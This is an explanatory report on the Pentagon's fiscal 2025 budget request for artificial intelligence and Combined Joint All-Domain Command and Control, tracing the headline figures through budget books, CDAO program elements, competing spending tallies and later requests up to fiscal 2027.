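# The Pentagon's Fiscal 2025 Request for Artificial Intelligence and Joint Command and Control, and What Congress Enacted

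## The March 2024 request and how to read a defense budget

On March 11, 2024, President Joe Biden sent Congress a budget request that included $849.8 billion for the US Department of Defense in fiscal 2025, the government's budget year from October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025. The department's accompanying briefing slides listed $1.8 billion for artificial intelligence (AI) and $1.4 billion for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), an effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services and with allies. Both are headline figures, meaning department-wide totals that officials announce for a theme. Congress does not appropriate money under those names. Anyone citing these figures needs to know the steps between a request and actual funding, and which document contains which kind of number.

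### From request to money

A budget request is the President's proposal and provides no money. Congress responds to it with two kinds of law. The first is the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) describes that act as setting policy and authorizing appropriations without providing budget authority, which is the legal power to commit the government to spend. It treats the authorized amounts as an indicator of Congress's view of a program. Budget authority comes from the second kind of law, an appropriations act. Congress can authorize one amount for a program and appropriate another, and the appropriated amount determines how much can be spent. When no appropriations act is ready in time, Congress passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies in its place, usually at the previous year's rate, and fiscal 2025 ended under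 one.

Congress appropriates defense money to accounts, which fall into a few large groups: military personnel, operation and maintenance, procurement, military construction, and research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E). The Congressional Research Service (2024) charts each group's share of the fiscal 2025 request. RDT&E came to $143.2 billion, about 17 percent of the total. It is divided into program elements, numbered lines that each fund a defined set of activities. Readers can use these lines to follow a particular office's money from year to year. Funding for a theme such as AI may be spread across many program elements and other accounts.

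The Comptroller, who is the department's chief financial officer, publishes a set of books with each request. The Department of War's *Defense Budget Materials* (the Pentagon now uses that name) lists the ones for fiscal 2025. The briefing slides and the Overview book explain the request in terms of policy. The National Defense Budget Estimates, known as the Green Book, hold the long-run totals and the price indexes for removing inflation. Then come the line-by-line books, one for each group of accounts:

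- M-1 for military personnel
- O-1 for operation and maintenance
- P-1 for procurement
- R-1 for RDT&E, with every unclassified program element and its amount
- C-1 for military construction

All of these record what the department asked for. The amounts it received appear later, in the appropriations law and in a department report called the DD 1414, which lists each line's requested amount, the changes made to it and the resulting base.

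### The office and the concept

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the Pentagon's central office for data and AI. Much of its work is building dashboards and analytics on Advana, the department's shared data platform, and one of its tools has stopped more than $14.5 billion in erroneous payments since December 2020, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2024). The office has its own program elements, but it is one of several organizations that share the AI total.

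CJADC2 is a concept for how forces should share information, and it has no single program office or price tag. *Pentagon's historic R&D request has billions for advanced networks, AI* (2023), from the trade publication C4ISRNET, described it as a vision of a wholly connected military, with data moving securely between forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The article also reported that defense officials expect never to formally finish it. The department's budget slides called it JADC2 until the fiscal 2025 request. The added "C" stands for "Combined" and refers to allies.

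AI and CJADC2 overlap, because the CDAO does part of the CJADC2 work. According to an article in the vLex archive, an official named Miller divided the fiscal 2024 JADC2 request into five pieces, which add up to $1.401 billion: $66 million for the Army's Project Convergence, $192 million for the Navy's Project Overmatch, $500 million for the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, $28 million for the Joint Staff and $615 million for the CDAO. The CDAO's share paid for the common data layer, mission command applications and a series of exercises called the Global Information Dominance Experiments. Adding the AI and CJADC2 headline figures to get $3.2 billion would be unsafe, because nothing published with them rules out that some CDAO money is counted in both.

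### The two figures and their scale

Both numbers appear on slide 15, "Innovation and Modernization," of the Defense Department's fiscal 2025 briefing. The department says the AI money is for building and adopting responsible AI and machine-learning capabilities on secure platforms, developing the workforce, and managing and modernizing data across the department. It says the CJADC2 money is for changing how the military commands its forces, so that commanders keep an advantage in decision-making as the data of modern warfare grow more complex.

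The Overview book's summary chapter lists "Responsible Artificial Intelligence" among the things that RDT&E supports, along with 5G and experimentation, but gives no amount for it. A citation for the $1.8 billion should therefore point to the slides.

Both sums are small relative to the whole request. The $1.8 billion AI figure is about 0.2 percent of $849.8 billion, and the CJADC2 figure is a little less. The AI figure also equals about 1.3 percent of the $143.2 billion RDT&E request, but some of the AI money may fall outside that budget. The slide lists AI beneath the RDT&E line, which suggests that it is part of RDT&E, but the department does not state there that all of the money is. The description includes workforce development and routine data management, which the Pentagon often funds from operation and maintenance. The slide alone therefore does not establish that 1.3 percent of RDT&E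 goes to AI, and officials could not list the programs in the total when reporters asked.

### Flat against fiscal 2024

A year earlier, the department had asked for the same amounts. Slide 15 of the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Request* (2023) lists $1.8 billion for AI, with the same description as in the fiscal 2025 request, and $1.4 billion for JADC2. The table shows both requests, with some other items for comparison. Its rows overlap, so they do not add up to the total.

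| Item ($ billion) | Fiscal 2024 request | Fiscal 2025 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department total | 842.0 | 849.8 | +0.9% |
| RDT&E | 145.0 | 143.2 | −1.2% |
| AI | 1.8 | 1.8 | none visible |
| JADC2 / CJADC2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | none visible |
| Science and technology (early-stage RDT&E) | 17.8 | 17.2 | −3.4% |
| Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve | 0.687 | 0.450 | −34% |
| Office of Strategic Capital | 0.115 | 0.144 | +25% |
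| Cyberspace activities | 13.5 | 14.5 | +7.4% |
| Readiness | 146.0 | 147.5 | +1.0% |
| Columbia-class submarine | 6.2 | 9.9 | +60% |

This compares one request with another, the only like-for-like comparison available in March 2024. Congress had not yet passed full-year defense appropriations for fiscal 2024, so the earlier $1.8 billion was still a proposal. Roll Call's *Pentagon's priority on AI spending could shield it from cuts* (2024) quoted Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, on the delay, which meant officials had to "cannibalize some things" to keep others going. The choice of baseline also matters for the department's total. The $849.8 billion request was 0.9 percent above the fiscal 2024 request but 4.0 percent above the continuing resolution then in force, and the department published both comparisons.

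A flat amount in dollars buys less each year. Mike Rogers (2024), the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, told a hearing that April that a rise of about 1 percent in defense spending amounted to a 2 percent cut after inflation, which implies inflation of roughly 3 percent. At that rate, $1.8 billion in fiscal 2025 buys what about $1.75 billion bought the year before, a loss of about $50 million, and CJADC2 loses about $40 million. With 2 percent inflation, the losses would be closer to $35 million and $27 million. Rogers was arguing that the budget was too tight, and the RDT&E price index in the Green Book is a better measure of inflation than a round number from an opening statement.

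A better deflator would not help much here, though, because the headline figures are too coarse. Each is rounded to the nearest $100 million, so the true AI amount in either year could be anything from $1.75 billion to $1.85 billion. The request could have grown or shrunk by nearly $100 million without changing the figure on the slide, and that is more than the whole effect of inflation. The slides are good evidence that the department did not seek a large increase for AI, but not that its real AI funding fell.

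### The spending caps

Officials attributed the flat figure to the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which Biden signed in June 2023 in a deal to lift the federal debt ceiling. The act capped discretionary spending (the part that Congress appropriates each year) for fiscal 2024 and 2025. In DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn't request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024), a Pentagon spokesperson said that the caps were mandatory and that exceeding them would trigger sequestration, an automatic across-the-board cut. Within those limits, the spokesperson said, the department had put readiness and people first and trimmed programs that would not deliver until the 2030s. Officials added that the flat AI request did not mean they now considered the technology less important. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, made the same case to reporters, and C4ISRNET quoted her naming AI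 among the investments that continued "even under the FY25 cap".

The cap held total defense spending, including the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work, to $895 billion, about 1 percent more than the $886.3 billion requested for fiscal 2024. Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin (2024) presented the $849.8 billion request to the Senate as consistent with that limit. At the same hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2024), chairman Jack Reed noted that the request was lower than the department had earlier planned. Days before the release, Inside Defense had reported that comptroller Mike McCord expected the budget to emphasize innovation despite a 1 percent cut to the total. Since the request was larger than the previous year's, that makes sense only as a cut from the earlier plan.

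Some of the department's "targeted reductions" should be read the same way. The Overview book's three examples are the Navy's next-generation fighter, the Air Force's Next Generation Air Dominance program, and a Space Force demonstration and experimentation tranche. Yet the request for the Air Force program rose from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. It was a reduction only from what the Air Force had earlier planned to request. Without the AI plan that preceded the caps, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether AI funding was reduced in the same way.

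The cap does not by itself explain the AI figure. The act limited total defense spending but set no ceiling for AI or RDT&E, and the department shifted a good deal of money within that limit. The Army's RDT&E request fell by $1.7 billion and the Navy's by $1.2 billion, while the department's total for RDT&E fell by only $1.8 billion, so the rest of the department must have asked for about $1.1 billion more. The request for cyberspace activities rose by $1 billion, and the request for the Columbia-class submarine rose by $3.7 billion, more than the AI and CJADC2 figures combined. Raising AI by a tenth would have taken $180 million, about 0.02 percent of the request and less than the $237 million cut from the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, a fund for trying out new technology in joint exercises.

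Senior officers and officials also described the budget as a set of priorities. General C.Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Appropriations Committee (2024) that under the caps the budget put readiness and people ahead of programs for future capability. The Navy's chapter of the Overview states more directly that the Navy made "a conscious decision to protect our people and readiness" and reduced acquisition to pay for it. The Navy's operation and maintenance funding rose 3.6 percent and its research and development funding fell 4.5 percent, which is consistent with that decision.

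AI funding held its nominal level of $1.8 billion in a year when RDT&E as a whole shrank and early-stage research shrank faster, which is consistent with Hicks's statement that the department had tried to protect it. Under the caps, any increase had to be offset elsewhere, but the department itself chose to hold AI funding steady while it changed funding for cyberspace activities and submarines.

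## What the $1.8 billion for AI counts, and why other totals differ

When DefenseScoop asked in March 2024 what made up the $1.8 billion, Pentagon officials could not immediately confirm or list all of it. No full itemized list seems to have appeared since, and the slide describes the figure only briefly. Other published totals, both official and commercial, range from under $50 million to more than $20 billion, depending mostly on what is counted as AI.

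### The department's own tally

The closest thing to a breakdown is in a different budget document, for the previous fiscal year. The Department of Defense's *President's Budget (PB) 2024 Budget Request* (2023), an overview of spending on information technology (IT) and cyberspace, shows $941 million for AI: $568 million for defense-wide agencies, $241 million for the Army, $69 million for the Air Force and $63 million for the Navy. According to a note in the overview, the CDAO supplies the department's total for AI, which includes "embedded AI" outside the IT budget.

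If the $941 million is part of that year's $1.8 billion, as the note implies, then IT made up about half of the total and AI built into other systems made up most of the rest. Applying that split to fiscal 2025 would be a guess. The matching overview for fiscal 2025 would be the place to start narrowing down the figure. It came out nearly two months after the main request, according to Deltek's *Defense IT and Cyberspace Activities FY 2025 Budget Highlights* (2024).

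Even the $941 million depends on how the spending is labeled. A chart in the same fiscal 2024 overview divides the same IT request by priority and shows at most $333 million for AI, so the two figures differ by a factor of at least 2.8.

Congress had already asked for such a breakdown in the statement accompanying the fiscal 2021 appropriations, which directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, later absorbed by the CDAO, to inventory every AI activity with its appropriation, project number, line number and funding. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the inventory the center delivered in April 2021. It identified 685 project and line-item accounts with AI activities but gave no funding total, because AI has no budget line of its own. It also left out all classified work and everything funded through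 operation and maintenance, including the center's own operating budget. The budget documents for those activities were not yet fully machine-readable, and nobody could estimate how many activities were missing.

Only 135 of the 685 activities had appeared in that year's IT budget submission. The rules for that submission exempt work embedded in weapon systems because it is not readily identifiable in the budget. The IT overview therefore probably covers a minority of the department's AI projects.

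GAO also surveyed 39 defense organizations and found no consistent definition of AI or method for identifying and tracking it. The center had sorted its inventory into "core AI," "AI enabled" and "AI enabling" activities, but GAO left the definitions out of its public report because the department considered them sensitive. A total could vary greatly depending on which categories it included. If the terms have their ordinary meanings, research on a new learning algorithm is core AI, a drone that uses the algorithm is AI-enabled, and the data platform behind it is AI-enabling. The department has not said which categories the $1.8 billion includes, though the references to secure platforms and data management suggest that a good deal of it is for AI-enabling activities.

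In 2020, the Department of Defense's inspector general called for a standard definition of AI and a process to account accurately for AI projects. The CDAO issued a common lexicon in September 2023. After President Biden's executive order on AI that October, the Office of Management and Budget asked the department for a plan to capture its AI investments, and the department replied with a roadmap that included milestones and completion dates. GAO accepted the reply and closed its recommendation on the inventory. However, the roadmap is not a published count of AI spending, and GAO's account of it does not explain the March 2024 figure.

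Neither GAO nor the Congressional Research Service appears to have analyzed the $1.8 billion. GAO's study came out two years before the request. The Congressional Research Service's table of fiscal 2025 defense appropriations lists the money by title, such as procurement or RDT&E, and has no row for AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the Pentagon's research spending on AI and autonomy in 2020, too early to cover this request.

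NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, reports AI spending more clearly than the Pentagon does. It publishes two amounts for nondefense AI research. "Core AI" covers projects whose main emphasis is AI, and "AI Crosscut" covers AI investments within projects that mainly concern something else. The Pentagon's slide gives a single number without indicating which of these it resembles.

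### Lines with AI in their names

Anyone can make a count of their own by going through the R-1 and adding up the program elements named for AI. In the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2024), the Army has three:

| Army program element | Stage of research | FY2023 actual ($ million) | FY2024 request ($ million) | FY2025 request ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0601601A | Basic research | 8.0 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
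| 0602180A | Applied research | 15.5 | 24.1 | 20.3 |
| 0603040A | Advanced technology | 6.2 | 13.2 | 18.3 |
| Total | | 29.6 | 48.0 | 48.9 |

This method gives exact amounts that anyone can reproduce. The lines also show changes that a rounded total would hide, such as the shift in the fiscal 2025 request from applied research toward advanced technology.

But $48.9 million is far too low a figure for the Army's AI spending. It equals about 0.35 percent of the Army's $14.1 billion RDT&E request. In fiscal 2024, the three lines came to $48.0 million, while the IT overview listed $241 million for Army AI in the IT budget. Even if all three lines fall within that $241 million, a search by name misses four-fifths of it, not counting any AI in weapons. Searching the Navy, Air Force and defense-wide sections as well would raise the total but would still miss AI spending that isn't identified by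 name.

A search by name can miss AI spending because the Pentagon names most program elements after a weapon, a mission or a field of research. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center described AI as a capability embedded in other systems. All three Army lines pay for early-stage research. When a technique moves into a vehicle or an aircraft, the spending on it will usually move to that system's line, whose name doesn't mention AI. For example, the Army requested $127.9 million to develop its Future Tactical Unmanned Aircraft System. A search by name counts none of that money, even if the aircraft's software uses AI.

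The public budget books do not show whether any of the money for classified programs is for AI. These programs make up $35.1 billion of the RDT&E request, or about a quarter. The Army's part of the R-1 lists them under line number 999 as "Classified Programs," with an amount and no further description. The Army's classified request rose from $28 million to $584 million between the two years, an increase more than ten times the size of its three AI lines. The R-1 also leaves out any AI money in the operation and maintenance accounts.

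### Keywords in program descriptions

Searching the longer program descriptions finds AI work that isn't evident from the line names, but greatly overcounts it. Deltek, a market-research firm that advises government contractors, runs such a search every year on the RDT&E and procurement requests. Its *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) put the fiscal 2025 total at $20.9 billion, more than eleven times the $1.8 billion headline figure. RDT&E accounted for $19.8 billion of that total, almost 14 percent of the department's RDT&E request.

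Deltek's analysts search for keywords and count the full amount of every investment that matches. If a missile program worth $500 million has a $5 million project on machine learning, all $500 million goes into the total. Deltek warns that its figures cover programs that use AI "in part or in total," that the available data do not allow a finer split, and that the sums are not the AI budget of any part of the department.

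Year-to-year changes show the problem most clearly. Deltek's total for fiscal 2025 was $2.4 billion below the fiscal 2023 enacted level, a decline the firm attributed partly to the Army's Missile Defense Systems Integration program. The R-1 shows that line falling from $117.7 million in fiscal 2023 to $13.0 million in the 2025 request. Deltek's count therefore includes a drop of roughly $105 million in "AI-related" spending, though the money may have had little to do with AI. The number of matching investments rose over the same period. The $20.9 billion total is a reasonable guide for contractors looking for work, but it is a poor estimate of what the Pentagon spends on AI.

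The department has tried an automated count of its own. In April 2024 Heidi Shyu, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, presented slides at a webinar run by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade group, which reproduced them in *FY25 DoD S&T Budget Priorities* (2024). The slides sort $16.8 billion of the $17.2 billion request for science and technology into 14 critical technology areas. The largest, "Trusted AI & Autonomy," has $4.9 billion. According to a footnote, an algorithm on Advana that was still in beta testing did the sorting.

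One official count of AI and autonomy, limited to early-stage research, was more than two and a half times the official count of AI across the whole department. Including autonomy must explain some of the difference, since research on an uncrewed vehicle can qualify without any machine learning. The algorithm may explain more of it. The 14 amounts add up to the total, apart from rounding, so the department did not count any money twice, but it also had to assign 98 percent of the science and technology budget to a category. A project that only loosely fits "Trusted AI & Autonomy" could easily have been put there because no other category fit better.

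### The totals for fiscal 2026 and 2027

Later requests contain much larger figures, but the labels in the right-hand column show why they are not directly comparable with the $1.8 billion. The figures for fiscal 2022 and 2023 come from the Fox News article *Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in 'race to achieve superiority'* (Elkind, 2023).

| Fiscal year | Amount requested | What the department called it |
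|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $874 million | AI |
| 2023 | No figure given | |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and CJADC2 |

Without a program list for either year, it is unclear whether the apparent doubling between fiscal 2022 and 2024 reflects more spending, a wider definition of AI, or both.

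The Department of Defense's slide on innovation for fiscal 2026 lists the $13.4 billion for systems in the air, on land and at sea and has no line for AI, so the figure does not measure the same thing as the $1.8 billion. It also includes mandatory money that the department expected from a reconciliation bill, which is separate from the annual appropriations. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reported that this was the first time the department had listed autonomy separately. About $12 billion was for vehicles: $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems. Most of that is for buying or developing machines, some of which people steer remotely.

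Press coverage blurred the distinction. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) described the sum as an investment in AI and autonomy with "a dedicated budget line." The department had given the theme a category in its presentation, but the money was still spread across many budget lines. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the relevant terms in the documents for 348 lines, 62 of them in procurement.

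For fiscal 2027 the department did publish a partial breakdown. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives these components of the $58.5 billion:

- $46.0 billion for a government-owned "AI Arsenal" of computing infrastructure
- $6.8 billion to build AI into platforms, systems and daily work
- $2.3 billion for two CJADC2 systems, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network
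- $2.2 billion for AI research and development

They add up to $57.3 billion, which leaves $1.2 billion unexplained. The book's first chapter describes the $58.5 billion as money for AI and CJADC2 together, while the third calls the same amount an investment in AI. Comparing the third chapter's description alone with the fiscal 2025 slide would make AI funding appear to have risen more than thirtyfold.

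Most of that increase is one purchase of computing power. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) explains that the $46.0 billion would pay for shared infrastructure to replace the separate clusters of processors that parts of the department now buy. It would also pay for regional computing centers and containerized equipment that units can take into the field. The request assumed that Congress would provide this multi-year money through another reconciliation bill. The same document requests $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence," with details available only at a higher classification. The Overview's list of components does not show where that amount belongs.

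The fiscal 2027 request counts autonomy separately, and what counts as autonomy also varies between documents. The Overview book lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), the briefing slides for the same request, lists $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and another $20.6 billion for other autonomous systems. The totals differ partly because the drone dominance figure includes $14.4 billion for defenses against drones, which the Overview book counts elsewhere.

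Subtracting the infrastructure and the two CJADC2 systems from the $58.5 billion leaves $10.2 billion, the figure most comparable to the $1.8 billion for fiscal 2025. The two figures are still not comparable enough to calculate a growth rate. The largest named part of the $10.2 billion is $6.8 billion for building AI into other systems, and without a program list for fiscal 2025, nobody outside the department can tell how much of that kind of work the $1.8 billion included.

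## Finding the CDAO and JADC2 money in the budget lines

Searching the R-1 by name misses most of the Pentagon's AI work, but it works better for a single office with its own program elements. The Department of Defense's R-1 for fiscal 2025 includes four lines requesting money for the CDAO, all in the defense-wide section, and a fifth with money only in earlier years.

| Program element | Line | FY2023 actual ($ million) | FY2024 request ($ million) | FY2025 request ($ million) |
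|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0604122D8Z | JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities | – | – | 222.9 |
| 0604123D8Z | CDAO Dem/Val Activities | 274.9 | 615.2 | 371.8 |
| 0604124D8Z | CDAO MIP (intelligence) | 70.8 | 34.4 | – |
| 0604133D8Z | Alpha-1 Development Activities | – | – | 53.3 |
| 0606135D8Z | CDAO Activities | 12.4 | 17.2 | 9.3 |
| Total | | 358.0 | 666.8 | 657.3 |

The lines are easy to miss because only two of the four active ones have the office's name in their titles. A search for "CDAO" finds $381.1 million of the fiscal 2025 request and misses the other $276.3 million. The R-1 also groups lines by stage of development, so Dem/Val (short for demonstration and validation) and Alpha-1 are under system development, while the JADC2 line is on the next page under management support, an odd place for a software program.

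### What the four lines buy

HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts and budgets, summarizes each budget line but does not give amounts for the projects within it. Those amounts are in the RDT&E justification book of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the part of the Pentagon that includes the CDAO.

HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* describes four kinds of work. The Data Integration Layer is software that takes in data from separate systems, converts them and routes them to users, including across networks with different classification levels. Commanders use those data through Mission Command Applications. A third project puts software on classified networks such as the Pacific Fleet's and supplies a data layer for the Joint Fires Network, a system for planning strikes across the services. The budget line also funds the Global Information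 Dominance Experiments.

The experiments have the most public evidence behind them. According to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the CDAO holds one about every three months and had completed twelve. They run on operational networks with live data, and each builds on the results of earlier ones. Some aim to share data among the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations by region or specialty. Others aim to find and strike targets faster across the services, or to share data with allies. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours rose tenfold after it adopted capabilities from one experiment. The CDAO also joined two large data systems so that planners could immediately see the logistics problems in a proposed operation, instead of combining documents and slides by hand as they had before.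 These are the military's own accounts, and the increase in targets does not show whether the additional ones were correct.

The data layer changed after the request. The CDAO began work on it in 2023 as a system to connect data sources. Under new leadership, officials described it to GAO as a computing environment that links data held in many places, and said the department would have no single repository or integration layer. The budget description therefore reflects the CDAO's purchasing plans as of March 2024 and may not match what it built.

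Dem/Val is the largest and most varied line. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* lists a project called AI/ML Scaffolding, which develops testing frameworks, tools and reference designs for AI across the department. The line also pays for Advana, digital workforce training, data quality improvements, and SUNet, a secure platform on which outside partners can develop AI. It supports the Defense Digital Service, a team that builds prototypes, responds to crises and pays outsiders to find security flaws. Much of this work is data infrastructure, and little of it is AI that a soldier would use directly.

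The boundary between Dem/Val and Alpha-1 is unclear. According to HigherGov's summary, the scaffolding project provides department-wide services for AI development "through Alpha-1." Some Alpha-1 work therefore appears to be funded from the Dem/Val line too, so the $53.3 million may not be all the CDAO wanted to spend on Alpha-1.

The smallest line, CDAO Activities, pays for work on responsible AI. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* describes a toolkit for assessing AI systems, an online portal for AI assurance, and templates for documenting data and models. The line also funds a program that tests frontier AI models for weaknesses. This summary accompanies the fiscal 2026 request, so the line may not have covered all of this work in March 2024.

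### The apparent cut and the move of Project Maven

The Dem/Val request fell by $243.4 million, or 40 percent, from one year to the next, but two lines that were new in fiscal 2025, JADC2 and Alpha-1, together more than make up the drop. In Miller's breakdown of the fiscal 2024 JADC2 request, the CDAO was paying for a common data layer, command applications and the experiments, which are now the main contents of the JADC2 line. Because that line did not exist in fiscal 2024, the money for them must have been elsewhere in the CDAO's budget, and only the Dem/Val line was large enough to hold it.

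Across all the CDAO's lines, the request fell by $9.5 million, or 1.4 percent. That comparison includes $34.4 million for fiscal 2024 on the intelligence line. The R-1 lists that amount in its fiscal 2024 column, and HigherGov gives the same amount as that year's request. Without the intelligence line, the total rises by 3.9 percent. Neither figure supports a claim that the Pentagon tried to cut the office's research budget by two-fifths.

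This again compares one request with another. The R-1's 2024 column has the heading "FY 2024 PB Request with CR Adjustments," and according to a footnote the amounts reflect the annualized level of the continuing resolution. But the department made the adjustment in bulk, with an "Undistributed" entry of minus $5.3 billion for RDT&E as a whole. Without that entry, the total is $145.0 billion, the original request, so the program lines still hold the amounts the department asked for. HigherGov also lists $615.2 million as the fiscal 2024 request for Dem/Val. Its page for the following year labels the same number "Enacted," which cannot be right, because that page uses budget data released before Congress passed the fiscal 2024 appropriation.

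Later figures can differ a good deal from the request. For fiscal 2024, the CDAO Activities line had a request of $17.2 million and an actual amount of $13.0 million. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) is the document to use for what the office received that year, because it lists fiscal 2024 actuals.

The intelligence line ("MIP" stands for Military Intelligence Program) appears to have held the CDAO's share of Project Maven. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify objects in drone footage. In 2023, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the military and the intelligence agencies, took over that part of the work. HigherGov's summary of the line describes algorithm development, data preparation and experiments to build capabilities shared by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, with further details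 classified. DefenseScoop quoted similar wording in its coverage of Maven's budget.

The department requested nothing for this line in fiscal 2025, though a year earlier it had projected $38.5 million. The remaining money most likely moved with Maven to the imagery agency, but the R-1 does not show where it went because that agency's budget is classified. The empty fiscal 2025 column is good evidence that the money left the CDAO, but it does not mean that Maven ended.

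### Money outside the four lines

The $657.3 million covers only RDT&E, but there seems to be no procurement money to add. The Department of Defense's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2024) itemizes the $184.1 million that the Office of the Secretary of Defense requested for major equipment, with no separate item for the CDAO. Nearly all of the money is for a fund that helps small firms get new technology into production and for programs run by the acquisition office. The list includes "Advana Support for Ukraine," but under the comptroller, and the $3.7 million for it dates from before fiscal 2023.

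Operation and maintenance is a more serious omission, because the CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, drew its operating budget from that appropriation. A search for the CDAO's amount can start with the O-1 and the Department of Defense's *Defense Operations and Maintenance Overview* (2024). Without that amount, the $657.3 million is only the office's RDT&E request and should not be treated as its whole budget.

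The trade-press article *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25* (Martin, 2025) gives a much smaller figure, reporting that the department was "dedicating $139.9 million" to the CDAO for the year. No combination of the four lines adds up to that amount, but the article's list of activities matches one project within Dem/Val. The list begins with AI/ML Scaffolding and continues with testing tools, model monitoring and DREAM, the reference design that HigherGov places in the same project. It omits Advana and the JADC2 experiments. The $139.9 million is therefore probably the request for AI/ML Scaffolding, which would make it 38 percent of the Dem/Val line and 21 percent of the CDAO's RDT&E request. The project's page in the justification book would show whether this is right. The word "dedicating" is also wrong, since Congress had not yet passed full-year funding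 when the article came out in February 2025.

### The rest of the $1.4 billion

The CDAO's JADC2 line is 16 percent of the CJADC2 headline figure, which leaves nearly $1.2 billion to find elsewhere in the budget. Miller's breakdown for fiscal 2024 is the best guide to where it might be, because it gives an amount for each service.

Miller put the Army's Project Convergence, which tests ways to share data and communicate in battle, at $66 million. Two Army lines in the R-1 have "All Domain Convergence" in their titles, one for applied research and one for advanced technology. Together they fell from $47.6 million in the fiscal 2024 request to $36.0 million in fiscal 2025. If both belong to Project Convergence, the Army must have paid for the rest of the project from other lines.

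The Joint Staff's $28 million is easier to match to a budget line. The Joint Staff requested $28.5 million for fiscal 2024 and $29.7 million for fiscal 2025 to develop joint command and communications systems and assess whether they work together. It also requested $12.7 million in fiscal 2025 for a new line that, according to HigherGov's *Joint Staff Office of the Chief Data Officer (OCDO) Activities*, helps data flow between the Joint Staff and other organizations.

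Some budget lines support the effort even though their names don't mention it. The request includes $12.9 million for the Joint Tactical Information Distribution System. HigherGov's *Joint Tactical Information Distribution System (JTIDS)* describes work under that line to review current acquisitions and propose changes that help the services' systems work together. Counting all of these lines and the CDAO's in full brings the traced amount to about $314 million, or 22 percent of the headline figure.

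Most of the remainder should be in the two largest service programs, the Navy's Project Overmatch and the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, which together made up $692 million of the fiscal 2024 total, almost half. Project Overmatch builds communications that let dispersed ships and units operate together. The Advanced Battle Management System connects Air Force and Space Force programs so that commanders can direct forces from many locations.

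The CDAO's share may be higher than 16 percent. Miller's figure for the office was $615 million, and the fiscal 2024 request for Dem/Val was $615.2 million. The match is too close to be an accident, and it suggests that the department counted the entire Dem/Val line as JADC2, including any money then in it for general data and AI work. If the department did the same for fiscal 2025, the CDAO's share would be the JADC2 and Dem/Val lines together, $594.8 million, or about 42 percent of the $1.4 billion.

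The arithmetic is consistent with this reading but does not prove it. If the other four pieces of Miller's breakdown had stayed at their fiscal 2024 amounts, $786 million in all, adding the JADC2 line would bring the total to only about $1.0 billion. That is some $390 million short, and the Dem/Val line would fill nearly all of the gap. A much larger request for the Advanced Battle Management System could also fill it. Checking that program's request in the Air Force section of the R-1 would show which explanation is more plausible.

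### Whether the two headline figures overlap

The slides in the Department of Defense's *FY2025 Budget Request* list AI and CJADC2 separately but do not show whether a program can count toward both. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon trims tech research funding request* (2024) reported that AI feeds into CJADC2, and that comptroller Mike McCord told reporters AI was part of "so many things" that it was hard to break down in detail. The department therefore probably did not separate AI cleanly from CJADC2.

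The AI and JADC2 figures probably overlap, judging by the CDAO's budget lines. The Dem/Val line pays for AI testing, workforce training and data management, which all fit the slide's description of the AI money, but the department seems to have counted that line as JADC2 a year earlier. The JADC2 line also funds command applications meant partly to deliver AI capabilities faster.

If both headline figures include all four CDAO lines, adding them counts $657 million twice, and the combined request is closer to $2.5 billion than to $3.2 billion. Any AI spending within the services' CJADC2 programs could lower the total further. The $3.2 billion figure would be correct only if the department counted no money in both categories.

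### No framework for CJADC2 investment

Like outsiders, the Defense Department has trouble deciding what belongs in the CJADC2 total. GAO reported in April 2025 that the department had no framework to guide CJADC2 investments or track progress toward the goals. GAO's review took more than two years and included meetings with officials from all 11 combatant commands.

CJADC2 spending is hard to identify partly because the department's goal has changed. The department first promoted the idea in 2019 as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter," but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that vision as unrealistic and unhelpful. Since giving it up, the department has struggled to define which efforts and investments count as CJADC2.

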